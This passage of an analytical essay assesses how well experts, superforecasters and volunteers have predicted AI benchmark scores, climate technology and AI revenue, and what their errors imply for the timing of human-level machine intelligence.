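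The olympiad question also has a selection problem. Forecasters predicted when AI would win gold, and the question could resolve by 2025 only because AI won early. If progress had been slow, the question would still be open and nobody would count it as a success for the sceptics. Any early review of "when will it happen" questions will therefore overrepresent forecasts that were too late.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters therefore presumably offset their less accurate AI forecasts with more accurate ones on other subjects.

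Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better results on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology rather than special knowledge.

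The Institute compared participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Individual participants beat neither rule, although they did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have predicted the AI benchmarks very poorly.

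Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend. This supports reporting a group's median instead of quoting its most confident member.

The tournament's organizers hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to believe. So far it hasn't, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

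Forecasters in other contests have also underestimated scores on AI benchmarks. From 2021 to 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran forecasts of scores on tests including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters from the company Hypermind were the least accurate. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on the website Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

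*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims the reverse, that experts underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. In support, it quotes a sentence in which Steinhardt says only that progress was faster than forecasters expected and does not compare the two groups. The more detailed account is probably more reliable, and it agrees with the XPT.

### The first LEAP results

In late 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Because the forecast is for the best score, the 2026 result can't be lower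 than 33%.

The panel was wrong by four years on this question, but the test had only 15 problems. The forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and the result of 33% meant five. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. Counting only the best result also rewards luck, because one of the many models tested may happen to suit the problems.

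A reader of the Institute's post added that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some AI could already solve, which is still fast progress but less dramatic than a jump from one to five.

The panel did not all expect slow progress. A quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

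In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, with length measured by how long the tasks take humans. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

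That result already exceeds the public's median. The experts' forecast will be right only if the record rises by no more than about 10% in the rest of the year. They forecast growth equivalent to a doubling roughly every seven months from the April baseline, but the record doubled within three weeks. However, one model's release is a poor measure of a trend, and panelists who answered before 8 May were using an out-of-date figure.

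The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from the programming benchmark and the earlier XPT results that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" the progress of leading AI systems. This conclusion is reasonable for benchmark scores. The evidence comes from a small number of related questions, but most of the forecasts underestimated progress.

### Volunteers and public statements

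A group of volunteers did better at forecasting benchmark results. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the coming year, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. The 421 participants were unusual in that half expected HLMI by 2030 and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

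| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are less impressive than they look, because OpenAI announced a model called o3 while the survey was open. It raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record to 71.7%. The organisers updated the background figures only after several weeks, so some respondents were predicting a much smaller change than others. Even so, the forecasts were not systematically too low, unlike those of the expert panels.

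The volunteers' forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's baseline was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised a typical forecast to only about $19 billion. The volunteers also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

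The forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

Some individuals publish probabilities and score themselves. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22 for his predictions about AI, which he describes as slightly better than chance. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extend a numerical trend, and worse where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts. Even with written probabilities, he found some outcomes hard to judge because one forecast referred to "impressive" progress and another left out details of how to measure scores on Atari games, so he asked two specialists for help.

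Metaculus reviewed its record on AI, covering 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and 88 about quantities or dates. It found that the crowd's forecasts clearly beat naive baselines, and it disputed a published Brier score of 0.237 because that score came from a small subset of the questions. These reviews were possible because each forecast had a date, a probability and some rule for deciding the outcome.

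AMA answers rarely have all three. Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not release GPT-5 in 2024 is an exception. It came true, but he was describing his own company's plans.

Collections of dated predictions, such as the one Armstrong and Sotala analysed, are only a little easier to score. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed counts as too early, and none can be shown to be too late, so we can't yet tell from the failures whether forecasters are biased towards early dates.

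### From benchmarks to a date for HLMI

If experts underestimate progress on benchmarks, their dates for HLMI may also be too late. A date estimated by extrapolating benchmark scores should now be earlier. But people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about HLMI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. One crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about how far AI is from AGI.

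The volunteers' forecasts allow a small test of whether fast benchmark progress is good evidence for early HLMI. Volunteers who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, so if it were good evidence, they should have been more accurate in a year of rapid progress. Those who expected HLMI later were slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

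The definition of HLMI gives another reason for caution. It covers *every* task, so if task $j$ becomes feasible at time $T_j$, HLMI arrives at

$$T_{\text{HLMI}}=\max_j T_j.$$

If coding becomes feasible in 2027 instead of 2032, but the last physical task still takes until 2045, the date for HLMI doesn't change. The forecasts that have proved too pessimistic are mostly about language, mathematics and programming, whereas Levermore found that robotics had progressed more slowly than the 2016 respondents expected.

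This argument fails if the tasks affect one another. AI that can program and do research might speed up work on robotics, so an early date for coding could bring every other date forward. LEAP asked about hard programming problems for this reason. The existing results show that experts underestimated AI's scores on such problems, but not how much AI's programming ability speeds up the rest of AI research. Until someone measures that, the benchmark errors justify moving the HLMI date somewhat earlier, but not by any specific number of years.
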